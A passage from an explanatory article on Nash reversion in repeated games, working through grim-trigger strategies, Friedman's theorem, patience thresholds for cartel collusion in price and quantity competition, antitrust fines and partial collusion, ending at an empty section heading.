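# Nash reversion in repeated games: sustaining collusive prices and penalties, and choosing the punishment

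## Repeated games and the threat of returning to one-shot play

Nash reversion is a way for players in a repeated game to keep to an agreement that no court will enforce. Everyone takes the agreed actions until someone deviates, and after that everyone plays as they would have without an agreement. Economists use the idea mainly to explain how rival firms can keep prices high without a contract, since price-fixing contracts are unlawful in most countries. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a set of actions, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone.

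A player who cheats on such an agreement gains once, then earns less in every later period because play returns to ordinary competition. The agreement holds when the later losses, weighted by how much the players value the future, outweigh the one-time gain.

### One round and many

The stage game is the game played in a single period. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

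| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game (the one-shot equilibrium), although both players would prefer the 3 they each get from mutual cooperation. If the players are two firms, cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting it. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) defines full collusion as the outcome with the highest joint payoff. In the table, this is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6, compared with 5 when only one player defects and 2 when both do.

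Now suppose the same two players meet every period, with no foreseeable last period, and each sees everything the other has done. Each player compares streams of payoffs using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after. A low δ can reflect impatience or a real chance that the relationship will end before the next period.

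Discounted sums are awkward to compare with the numbers in the table, so game theorists multiply them by 1 − δ to get the average payoff:

average payoff = (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀ is the payoff in the first period, u₁ in the next, and so on. A player who earns 3 in every period has an average payoff of exactly 3. A player who earns 5 once and 1 ever after has 5(1 − δ) + δ. In this form the present period carries weight 1 − δ and the whole of the future carries weight δ.

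### Why the threat is credible

A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action for every possible history of play, including histories that the players never expect to see. Under Nash reversion in the prisoner's dilemma, each player starts by cooperating and continues until someone defects, then defects forever. Game theorists often call this strategy a grim trigger.

The players' plans form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if no player can gain by departing from them at the outset. This test is weak because it allows threats that players would never want to carry out. For example, a firm might deter a rival by threatening to sell below cost for ever if the rival cuts its price. If the rival believes the threat, it never cuts its price, and the firm never has to act. But if the rival did cut its price, the firm would lose money by carrying out the threat. Subgame perfection rules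 out such threats by requiring the plans to be in equilibrium after every possible history, so that each player would want to carry out its threats if it had to.

Nash reversion is a credible punishment because carrying it out is in each player's own interest, so no further threat is needed to enforce it. Suppose someone has defected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and A expects B to defect in every period from now on, whatever A does. A's choice today then affects only today's payoff, so A defects and gets 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way. The argument also applies to other games. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) uses the general fact that repeating a one-shot equilibrium forever is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

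The trigger has to respond to a deviation by any player, including the player's own. Ray's lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2006) distinguish a plan that meets this condition from one in which a player reacts only to the opponent's defections. Suppose both players follow the second plan and A has just defected against a cooperating B. B will now defect, while A is supposed to cooperate because A has seen only cooperation from B. A would earn 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A would not follow the plan, and the plan is not subgame perfect.

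### Checking one deviation at a time

The one-shot deviation principle makes subgame perfection much easier to verify. In a repeated game with discounting, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if no player, after any history, can gain by departing from its strategy in a single period and returning to it in the next. Without this principle, we would have to check infinitely many possible deviations after each of infinitely many histories.

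*An Infinite Extensive Form* (Ray 2006) traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming and gives a short proof. Suppose a scheme of many departures beats the prescribed strategy by a definite amount. Discounting makes the distant departures nearly worthless. Payoffs in the table run from 0 to 5, so with δ = 0.9 everything from the fiftieth period on can change the average payoff by at most 5 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.03. Some finite number of the departures must therefore be profitable without the rest. If the last of these raises the player's payoff from that point on, it is a profitable single deviation. If it does not, removing it leaves a shorter scheme that does at least as well. Repeating this step must eventually produce a profitable single deviation.

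The argument depends on discounting, as Ray shows with an artificial game. One person chooses *a* or *b* in every period for ever, and receives 1 if they choose *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* is a mistake, but switching to *a* in any single period would not raise the payoff.

The principle leaves two calculations for the prisoner's dilemma, because the plan distinguishes only two kinds of history.

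- **Nobody has defected yet.** Following the plan gives an average payoff of 3. Defecting once and then following the plan gives 5 in the current period and 1 in every later one, for an average of 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.
- **Somebody has defected.** Following the plan gives 1. Cooperating once, against a player who defects, gives 0 now and 1 afterwards, for an average of δ, which is less than 1. No player gains by departing, whatever the discount factor.

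Cooperation therefore holds exactly when δ is at least 1/2. A player with δ = 0.9 compares 3 from cooperating with 1.4 from defecting and cooperates, while one with δ = 0.4 compares 3 with 3.4 and defects. Defecting gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later period, and at δ = 1/2 those later losses are worth exactly 2 today. Ray's version of the game has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the threshold is again 1/2 because the gain and the loss per period are both 1. The general formula for the patience threshold shows exactly how it depends on the size of the gain relative to the loss.

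The same check applies outside pricing. *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* (2014) uses the one-shot deviation principle to analyze wireless operators sharing a band, where the only one-shot equilibrium has every operator transmitting across the whole band.

### Friedman's theorem

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) proved the general result behind the example. "Supergame" is an older word for a repeated game. For any one-shot equilibrium of the stage game, and any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players earn those payoffs on average, provided they are patient enough.

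The proof is the prisoner's dilemma calculation with letters in place of numbers. Let player *i* earn *v* under the agreement, *y* in the one-shot equilibrium, and at most *d* in the period when it deviates. The players keep to the agreement until someone deviates and then play the one-shot equilibrium for ever. Player *i* stays in line if

v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δy.

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches *y*, which is less than *v*, so the condition holds once δ is close enough to 1. With finitely many players, the highest of their individual thresholds works for all of them. After a deviation the players repeat a one-shot equilibrium, so the punishment phase needs no further check.

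Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, present the theorem in this form and add that Friedman dealt explicitly only with Nash equilibria of the repeated game. His strategies also satisfied the stronger requirement.

The theorem also covers unequal shares. Suppose the two players toss a coin in public each period. On heads both cooperate, and on tails A defects while B cooperates. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Both averages exceed 1, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this arrangement. B is most tempted to defect on heads, when doing so would raise its current payoff from 3 to 5 but lower its average payoff in later periods from 1.5 to 1. B cooperates if 0.5δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.8, whereas equal shares require only δ ≥ 1/2.

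The theorem establishes what players can sustain but does not predict what they will do. Defecting in every period remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. Ray similarly warns that in price competition, the existence of a collusive equilibrium does not justify assuming that firms will reach the best one, or any of them. Something outside the theory, such as talk between the firms or a customary price, has to determine which equilibrium they reach.

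The theorem also needs a game without a known end. If the players know that round 100 is the last, nothing can deter defection in that round. Defection in round 99 then brings no further punishment, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Ray points out that this unravelling occurs in any game whose stage game has a single equilibrium, including quantity competition between firms. It need not occur when the stage game has two. In his two-round example, one equilibrium of the stage game pays each player 4 and another pays each 1. Players can sustain first-round actions that pay 5 each, although a deviator would get 6, by playing the better equilibrium in the second round if both cooperated and the worse one if either deviated. Cooperating yields 5 + 4δ and deviating yields 6 + δ, so the agreement holds if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3.

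Doubt about the other player can also sustain an agreement. Fudenberg and Maskin show that players in a long but finite game can approximately reach payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium if there is a small chance that each player is a type who keeps to the agreement until someone breaks it and plays the one-shot equilibrium afterwards.

### Payoffs below the one-shot equilibrium

Friedman's theorem covers only outcomes that give every player more than a one-shot equilibrium does. The folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, is broader. It covers outcomes that give each player more than their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds to them as well as possible. No equilibrium can give a player less, because the player could always get at least that much by responding as well as possible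 in each period to what the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst B can do to A is defect, which leaves A with 1, the same as the one-shot equilibrium payoff. Nash reversion can therefore support every outcome that any credible threat can support, as Ray notes. In quantity competition, a firm can sometimes push its rival below the one-shot equilibrium payoff. Ray gives an example from the economist Dilip Abreu in which two firms each choose a low, medium or high output. In the one-shot equilibrium, both choose medium and earn 7 each. Their best joint outcome is for both to choose low and earn 10 each. A firm that chooses high output can hold its rival to 0. Friedman's theorem covers only payoffs above 7 for both firms, while the folk theorem covers those above 0.

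Colluders would seldom aim for less than they earn under competition, but the lower floor on payoffs matters when the gains are uneven. Fudenberg and Maskin's example is the Stackelberg outcome, in which one firm commits to a large output and the other adapts to it. The adapting firm earns less than in the one-shot equilibrium, so the threat of returning to that equilibrium cannot keep it from deviating. A lower floor also allows harsher punishments, which can sustain an agreement among less patient players.

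When a punishment pushes a player's payoff below the one-shot Nash level, the punisher may need an incentive to carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which the punisher loses 2 in every period spent holding the opponent to 0. One could threaten to punish a player who fails to punish, but each further punishment would have to be longer than the last, and discounting makes very long punishments scarcely worse than long ones, so the threats eventually fail to deter. In their solution for two players, any deviation leads each player to hold the other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of periods, after which both return to the agreement. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. The players accept the punishment because it leads back to the agreed payoffs.

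With three or more players, punishing everyone at once can fail because there may be no single set of actions that holds every player to their minimax payoff. In Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies, the other players instead punish the deviator for a limited time and then receive a small permanent bonus for doing so. The feasible payoffs must vary enough to reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which everyone always receives the same payoff, so no such reward is possible. The minimax payoff in that game is 0, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, however patient they are. Nash reversion avoids these complications.

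### Penalties, punishments and whose efficiency

The word "penalty" has a special meaning in research on Nash reversion in spectrum markets. *Quality Sensitive Price Competition in Spectrum Oligopoly* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2014) models licence holders who sell idle radio channels to other users. Buyers care about both price and transmission rate, and the penalty is a score that combines the two. It rises with price and falls with quality, and buyers take the channels with the lowest penalties. If the penalty is price minus a quality index, a channel of quality 3 at a price of 8 has a penalty of 5, so buyers prefer it to a channel of quality 0 at a price of 6. No buyer accepts a penalty above a ceiling *v*.

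Sellers want penalties, in this sense, to be high. A punishment is what the players do after a deviation. Under Nash reversion in the channel market, they return to competitive offers, which means lower penalties. A fine is a sanction from a court or competition authority. Fines can change whether firms want to collude, but they are not part of how colluding firms discipline one another.

"Efficiency" also needs a qualifier, because it does not count the buyers. Ghosh and Sarkar measure it as the sellers' expected profit divided by the most they could earn by acting together, and show that Nash reversion can bring patient sellers as close to that maximum as they like. By this measure, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma has an efficiency of 2/6, or one third, and mutual cooperation has an efficiency of 1. In the channel market, full collusion is perfectly efficient for the sellers,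 but it means that every seller sets its penalty at *v*, the worst offer a buyer will still accept.

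## How patient the players must be

Friedman proved that sufficiently patient players can keep to an agreement. To judge a particular agreement, an analyst must calculate how much patience is sufficient, which requires only three payoffs for each player.

### The threshold formula

Let C be what a player earns in each period while everyone keeps to the agreement. Let D be the most the player can earn in one period by deviating while the others keep to it, and N what it earns in the one-shot equilibrium that follows. The player stays in line under the same condition as in the proof of Friedman's theorem:

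C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN.

Solving for δ gives the patience threshold:

δ* = (D − C) / (D − N).

The numerator is the one-time gain from deviating, and the denominator is that gain plus C − N, the loss in each later period. The threshold is 1/2 when the gain equals the loss, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and 3/4 when the gain is three times the loss. Doubling every payoff leaves the threshold unchanged, so market size alone does not make collusion easier or harder.

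The same test also gives a maximum interest rate. A firm that can borrow and lend at a rate R per period has δ = 1/(1 + R), so it keeps to the agreement if R is at most (C − N)/(D − C). Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works through a prisoner's dilemma that also has a threshold of 1/2, or an interest rate of 100% per period.

If the game also ends after each period with probability θ, the weight on next period's payoff, δ, is (1 − θ)/(1 + R). With 5% interest and a 10% chance of ending, δ is about 0.86. Rasmusen warns that this works only if the game never approaches a date by which it is certain to have ended. If the players know that it will end before year 20, even if they don't know exactly when, the time remaining shrinks towards zero and cooperation unravels as it does in a finite game.

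The procedure has four steps.

1. Find the one-shot equilibrium and each player's payoff N.
2. Fix the agreed actions and find each player's payoff C. If any player's C is no higher than its N, the threat cannot restrain that player whenever a deviation pays.
3. For each player, hold the others to the agreed actions and find the action that pays the player most. Its payoff is D.
4. Compute (D − C)/(D − N) for each player. If all the players have the same discount factor, it must reach the highest of these numbers.

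If the players differ in patience, each player's discount factor must reach that player's own threshold. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) applies this test to two sellers, and collusion fails if either falls short. An agreement that passes the test at one discount factor also passes at every higher one, as the lecture notes *Infinitely Repeated Games* point out.

### Two firms choosing quantities

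Two firms make the same product at no cost. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. A firm producing *q* while its rival produces *r* earns *q*(1 − *q* − *r*), which is highest when *q* = (1 − *r*)/2.

In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm's output is the best reply to the other's, so both produce 1/3. If the firms maximized their joint profit, they would produce 1/2 in total, or 1/4 each. A firm whose rival produces 1/4 does best by producing (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8.

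| | Firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium (N) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| Full collusion (C) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Best deviation (D) | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | 3/32 ≈ 0.094 |

The deviator gains 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64 once and then loses 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72 in every later period. The threshold is

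δ* = (9/64 − 1/8) / (9/64 − 1/9) = 9/17 ≈ 0.53.

The firms are identical, so one calculation covers both. The slides *Collusion, Trade Agreements and Goodwill* use profits a hundred times larger, 12.5 with collusion and 11.11 without it, which gives the same threshold. A constant production cost below 1 does not change the threshold either, because it reduces all three profits in the same proportion.

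MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on cartels, extends the game to *n* firms that share the monopoly output equally. Its payoffs give a minimum discount factor of (*n* + 1)²/(*n*² + 6*n* + 1), which rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows.

### Firms choosing prices

Now suppose that *n* firms sell identical products at the same unit cost and choose prices instead of quantities. Buyers go to the cheapest seller and split evenly when prices are equal. In the one-shot equilibrium, competition drives the price down to cost, so N = 0. If the firms collude at a price that yields a total profit of π, each earns C = π/*n*. A deviator can charge a fraction less and take the whole market, so D is practically π. Therefore

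δ* = (π − π/*n*) / π = 1 − 1/*n*.

When two firms compete on price, the threshold is 1/2. Suppose they can sell a total quantity of 1 minus the price, and both charge 1/2. Each earns 1/8, as under collusion in the quantity game. A deviator earns 1/4 instead of 9/64, but then earns 0 instead of 1/9 during the punishment. The larger temptation and the harsher punishment nearly offset each other, so the threshold is close to the one in the quantity game.

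With more firms, the two games move apart.

| Number of firms | Threshold, choosing prices | Threshold, choosing quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A firm that cuts its price takes all its rivals' customers, and the more rivals it has, the smaller the share it gives up by deviating. In the quantity game, the rivals' output stays on the market during the period of the deviation, which limits the deviator's gain.

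Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report on merger control for the European Commission, use the price game as their base case. At a discount factor of 0.6, two firms can sustain the monopoly price while three have to sell at cost, so a merger from three firms to two could raise the price from cost to the monopoly level. They caution that this sharp switch is peculiar to the price game, where every price between cost and the monopoly price has the same threshold because π cancels out of the formula. In the quantity game, by contrast, firms that are too impatient for full collusion can still sustain partial collusion.

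### Slow reactions and changing markets

So far the rivals have responded to a deviation in the very next period. If it goes unseen for *k* periods, the deviator earns D in all of them before the punishment starts. The first *k* periods have a total weight of 1 − δᵏ, so the condition becomes

C ≥ (1 − δᵏ)D + δᵏN, or δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

If firms take *k* periods to detect a price cut, δ to the power *k* must reach the threshold that δ itself must reach when *k* = 1. For two price-setting firms, the required discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.71 when *k* is 2, to 0.84 when it is 4 and to 0.94 when it is 12. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same result for firms that detect price cuts immediately but can change their own prices only every *k* periods, and for firms that compete only every *k* periods. They cite the US government's bulk buying of vaccines, which makes each contract more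 tempting to undercut and delays retaliation.

The numerical results depend heavily on the length of a period. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a firm that resets its price monthly has a discount factor of 0.992 per month. Two such firms could collude even if each cut went unnoticed for seven years. Ten firms, with a threshold of 0.9, could tolerate a lag of 13 months. Ordinary interest rates therefore seldom prevent collusion among a few firms that watch one another closely. An analyst who expects such collusion to fail usually needs another reason, such as late data or a market that may not last. The formula assumes that the other firms are certain to discover the deviation after *k* periods. If they might mistake a price cut for weak demand, the firms need a different kind of punishment.

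Ivaldi and colleagues treat changes in the market in a similar way. Growth at a rate *g* multiplies the weight of the next period by 1 + *g*, which makes collusion easier as long as it does not attract new firms. A probability ρ that an outside innovation wipes out the existing firms multiplies the weight by 1 − ρ. For example, if δ is 0.9, demand shrinks by 10% a period and such an innovation has a 20% chance of arriving each period, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65, which is high enough for two price-setting firms to collude but not for three.

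### Unequal firms

When price-setting firms divide a market unevenly, the smallest firm has the most to gain from a price cut. A firm with market share *s* earns *s*π under the agreement and could take π by undercutting, so it needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to keep to the agreement. In a 70–30 split, the minimum is 0.3 for the larger firm and 0.7 for the smaller one.

Firms that differ in patience can still sustain an agreement by dividing the market unevenly. Suppose one firm has a discount factor of 0.4 and the other 0.7. An equal split fails because the first firm's discount factor is below the required 0.5. If the first firm gets 60% of the market, its threshold drops to 0.4 and the other's rises to 0.6, so both keep to the agreement. Each firm needs a share of at least 1 − δ, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1, so with constant shares the average discount factor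 must be at least 1 − 1/*n*. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, prove that the average discount factor determines whether price-setting firms can collude, with or without capacity limits.

Cost differences are harder to accommodate because they weaken the punishment. In the model that Ivaldi and colleagues use, buyers purchase a fixed amount at any price up to a limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the two firms have unit costs of 2 and 4. The firms agree to charge 10 and split the market equally.

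Under collusion, the high-cost firm earns 3 per unit of total demand. It could earn almost 6 by undercutting, and would earn nothing in a price war, so its threshold discount factor is (6 − 3)/6 = 1/2. The low-cost firm earns 4 under collusion and could earn almost 8 by undercutting. If collusion broke down, it would still earn 2 by serving the whole market at a price just below its rival's cost, so its threshold is (8 − 4)/(8 − 2) = 2/3. In general, the low-cost firm's threshold is 1/(2 − γ), where γ is twice the cost gap divided by that firm's margin under collusion. Here γ is 2 × 2/8 = 1/2. If γ were 1 or more, the low-cost firm would earn at least as much under competition and would have no reason to accept an equal split.

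The firms can reduce the problem by giving the low-cost firm more of the market, but this raises the other firm's threshold. The best split in this example gives the low-cost firm 4/7 of the market, which makes both thresholds 4/7, or about 0.57. That is lower than 0.67 but still above the 0.50 that firms with equal costs would need.

### Expected fines

A competition authority changes how patient firms must be to sustain collusion, because a conviction ends the cartel and brings a fine. Harrington's *Penalties and the deterrence of unlawful collusion* (2014) models both effects, using "penalties" to mean fines and damages. In each period of collusion, the authority convicts the firms with probability α, and after a conviction they compete for ever. Each period of collusion adds an amount *f* to what a firm would owe if convicted. A fraction β of the accumulated sum drops away every period,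 partly because evidence about the distant past is hard to find, so the sum grows towards a ceiling of *f*/β. A firm that deviates can still be convicted in that period, but not afterwards.

As the potential fine grows, quitting becomes more attractive. Collusion is hardest to sustain when the fine is close to its ceiling, where Harrington's condition rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(1 − α)(D − N − αf/β)],

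provided that the last bracket is positive. Without an authority, α is 0 and the formula is the familiar one.

In the two-firm quantity game with α and β both equal to 0.1, the risk of conviction raises the threshold from 0.53 to 0.59 even without a fine. If *f* is half of the extra profit that a firm makes from colluding (C − N), the threshold is 0.77. If *f* equals all of the extra profit, the threshold exceeds 1, so no amount of patience is enough.

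A fine per period of β/α times the extra profit always suffices. Harrington takes α to be between 0.05 and 0.2 a year and β between 0.025 and 0.125, which puts β/α between 0.125 and 2.5. For a fine that does not grow with the cartel's duration, the range is 5 to 20. The range is lower for a growing fine because it does not have to make collusion unstable immediately. If the firms foresee that the agreement will collapse when the fine gets large, they have nothing to lose by cheating just before then, and the agreement unravels from the start.

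This conclusion assumes that managers are very far-sighted. Harrington accepts that less far-sighted managers might collude for years before their cartel fell apart. The published estimates of α, roughly 0.13 to 0.17, also come only from cartels that authorities eventually caught. If many others escape, the true α is lower and the necessary fine is higher.

### Choosing among several one-shot equilibria

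The formula has used one N for each player because the quantity game has only one one-shot equilibrium. When the stage game has several, the players can agree to punish each deviator by reverting to the equilibrium that is worst for that player. Each player's N is then its payoff in that equilibrium. A lower N makes the denominator D − N larger and the threshold lower. The threat remains credible because each punishment is a one-shot equilibrium. Rasmusen gives a version of the folk theorem with a separate punishment equilibrium for each player.

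*Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) challenges the usual view that cost differences hinder collusion. If two firms have costs of 2 and 4, competition need not settle at a price of 4. Suppose both charge 3 and buyers choose the low-cost firm when prices are equal. The low-cost firm cannot gain by raising its price, because it would lose every customer, and the high-cost firm would have to sell below cost to win any. The same reasoning applies at any price from 2 to 4.

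The firms can therefore punish the high-cost firm by reverting to a price of 4, and the low-cost firm by reverting to a price of 2, at which it earns nothing. The low-cost firm's threshold then falls from 2/3 to (8 − 4)/8 = 1/2, the same as when the firms have equal costs.

This punishment requires the high-cost firm to offer a price of 2 for a product that costs it 4 to make. It sells nothing as long as its rival also charges 2, but it would lose money if the rival ever charged more. Many economists dismiss such equilibria as implausible. Miklós-Thal replies that in a market with three or more firms, the punishers could take turns posting the low price. With only two firms, a stick-and-carrot punishment can serve the same purpose if the firms are patient enough for some collusion. If neither reply is convincing, the threshold for an equal split remains 2/3.

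### Common mistakes

The threshold discount factor should be calculated from the most profitable deviation, and using a less profitable one is a frequent mistake. In the quantity game, a deviator that switches to its one-shot equilibrium output of 1/3 earns 5/36, while the best deviation earns 9/64. Using the first figure gives a threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.53, so firms with a discount factor of 0.51 would wrongly appear able to sustain collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* can assume that a deviating seller switches to the competitive price because its model allows no other deviation. If sellers could name any price, they might gain more by deviating, and the threshold could then be higher.

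In the price game, a deviating firm does best by slightly undercutting the others if their price is no higher than its own monopoly price. If their price is higher, it does better by charging its monopoly price. Miklós-Thal shows that this matters when costs differ, because a price that suits a high-cost firm may be well above the monopoly price of a low-cost one.

Another mistake is to check only one player or one period. If two firms have costs of 2 and 4, split the market equally and revert to a price of 4 after a deviation, a discount factor of 0.6 is high enough for the high-cost firm but not for its rival. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two price-setting firms whose demand is randomly 20% above or below average. A price cut is most tempting when demand is high, but the expected punishment is the same in every period, so the threshold discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

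The third mistake is to treat the distance between δ and δ* as a measure of how stable an agreement is. Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, notes that economists often do this, although in theory it matters only whether δ reaches δ*. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 has no reason to deviate whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.8. Bruttel did find somewhat more cheating among laboratory subjects when the threshold was higher, but the formula does not imply this result. A lower threshold does make collusion possible for a wider range of discount factors, which is useful to know when the analyst cannot observe the firms' patience.

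With enough data to estimate the payoffs and the discount factor, an analyst can instead measure directly how much a firm gains by staying in a cartel. Igami and Sugaya's *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (2021) does this for the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, using evidence from American courts and European agencies, and finds that the incentive to stay was probably negative in the short-lived vitamin C cartel.

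## Choosing how much to collude

Firms that are too impatient for full collusion may still be able to sustain partial collusion, because a less ambitious agreement often requires less patience. An analyst can therefore take the discount factor as given and look for the most profitable collusive level that firms can sustain. This approach keeps the punishment fixed as a permanent return to one-shot equilibrium play and changes only the collusive level. The other remedy for impatience is to threaten a punishment harsher than the one-shot equilibrium.

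### The lowest output that two firms can sustain

In the quantity game with two firms and no costs, suppose each firm agrees to produce *q*, somewhere between the full collusive output of 1/4 and the one-shot output of 1/3. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns C = *q*(1 − 2*q*). Its best deviation is to produce (1 − *q*)/2, which earns D = (1 − *q*)²/4, and after that it earns N = 1/9 a period. The two differences in the threshold formula factor neatly:

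D − C = (1 − 3q)²/4

D − N = (1 − 3q)(5 − 3q)/36

Dividing the first by the second gives a threshold for every output:

δ*(q) = 9(1 − 3q)/(5 − 3q).

The threshold is 0 at the one-shot output and climbs to 9/17 as *q* falls to 1/4. Both firms want *q* as low as possible, so they cut output until the threshold equals their own discount factor. Solving for *q* gives

q = (9 − 5δ)/(3(9 − δ)), for δ up to 9/17.

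When the discount factor is above 9/17, the formula would put output below 1/4, which the firms do not want, so they stay at 1/4. Solving the original condition without factoring it first gives a quadratic with two solutions. One is always 1/3, because repeating the one-shot equilibrium satisfies the condition at any discount factor, so the other is the useful one.

The collusive gain is the extra profit from full collusion, 1/8 − 1/9 for each firm.

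| Discount factor | Output per firm | Price | Share of the collusive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.363 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.303 | 0.394 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.425 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.271 | 0.457 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.490 | 99.7% |
| 9/17 ≈ 0.53 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 100% |

Firms with a discount factor of 0.3 make only 55% of the output cut that full collusion calls for, yet they collect 80% of the gain. Joint profit is a parabola in total output, with its peak at full collusion, so the first reductions in output are worth the most and the last ones almost nothing. The share of the gain that the firms miss is

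((9 − 17δ)/(9 − δ))²,

which shrinks to zero with the square of the remaining distance as δ nears 9/17. Efficiency moves less than the share of the gain, because it also counts the profit that the firms would earn without colluding. It is 89% in the one-shot equilibrium, 93% at δ = 0.1 and 98% at δ = 0.3.

MIT OpenCourseWare sets up the same problem for *n* firms and leaves the quadratic unsolved, noting only that more patient firms produce less, at the consumers' expense. The factoring trick works there too, and gives an output per firm of

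q = [(n + 1)² − δ(n − 1)(n + 3)] / {(n + 1)[(n + 1)² − δ(n − 1)²]}.

Five firms need a discount factor of at least 0.64 to sustain full collusion. At 0.5, they can still sustain a price of 0.40, compared with 0.17 in the one-shot equilibrium and 0.50 under full collusion. This gives them 92% of the profit gain from full collusion. Comparing 0.5 with the 0.64 threshold alone might wrongly suggest a competitive market.

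In the radio-channel market, where quality varies, sellers choose a schedule of penalties instead of a single output, but the same test applies.

### Why a little patience is enough

In the table, collusion is worth something at every discount factor above zero. If each firm produces 1/3 − *e*, slightly less than the one-shot output of 1/3, the one-time gain from deviating is 9*e*²/4 and the loss in each later period is *e*/3 − 2*e*². With *e* = 0.01, deviating gains 0.000225 once and costs 0.00313 a period, so a discount factor of 0.07 is enough to sustain collusion. Halving *e* cuts the gain to a quarter but the loss only to about a half, so for any discount factor above zero, some cut in output is small enough to sustain.

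Economists call the temptation to cheat second-order and the gain from cooperating first-order. At the one-shot equilibrium each firm is already producing its best reply, so a small change in its own output barely affects its profit. But a small cut by its rival raises the price on everything the firm sells, so both firms gain if both cut output slightly.

The argument does not require linear demand. The lecture notes *Infinitely Repeated Games* give a general version for two players who each choose a number. If payoffs change smoothly around the one-shot equilibrium, and each player's payoff there depends on what the other does, Nash reversion can sustain some outcome that both players prefer to that equilibrium. Firms that set prices for imperfect substitutes usually meet these conditions, because a small price cut wins only a few customers.

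The pattern also appears outside pricing. *A Model as a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Sorouri and Eshaghi Gordji, 2019) studies two partners who split a project's profit equally but each bear the cost of their own effort. In the one-shot equilibrium, both put in too little effort. In the simplest case, where one partner's effort does not make the other's more productive, they do best jointly by doubling their effort, which they can sustain if the discount factor is at least 1/2. Below 1/2, they can sustain at most 1 + 2δ times the one-shot effort. With a discount factor of 0.25, they can each put in 1.5 times the one-shot effort and get three quarters of the possible gain from cooperating.

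Scaling back the agreement helps only where a small deviation wins a small amount of business, so it doesn't help under price competition with identical products. There, a firm that slightly undercuts any price above cost takes the whole market, so every price above cost, up to the monopoly price, has the same threshold. Two firms can sustain all of these prices if their discount factor is at least 1/2 and none of them if it is lower. At a discount factor of 0.49 they sell at cost, while two firms in the quantity game hold the price at 0.487, close to the monopoly price of 0.5.

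### Leaving a margin

Firms that produce the lowest sustainable output are indifferent between keeping to the agreement and breaking it. If they believe their discount factor is 0.3 and it is really 0.29, each gains by deviating and the agreement fails. If they instead agree on the output that suits a discount factor of 0.25, they collect 71% of the collusive gain rather than 80%, but the agreement holds as long as the true discount factor is at least 0.25. A similar margin costs almost no profit when the discount factor is close to 9/17. Firms with a discount factor of 0.53 that plan for 0.50 lose only 0.3% of the gain.

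The theory gives no other reason for a margin, but Bruttel observed more cheating at higher thresholds, which is a further reason to leave one. A less ambitious level of collusion has a lower threshold, so it may also hold better among real people.

If the players differ in patience, the least patient one limits how far they can collude at a common level. Two firms in the quantity game with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.5 cannot sustain equal outputs below 0.287 each. They could do better with unequal outputs. Firms with unequal costs face the same problem of how to divide output.

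### Dividing the gains between unequal firms

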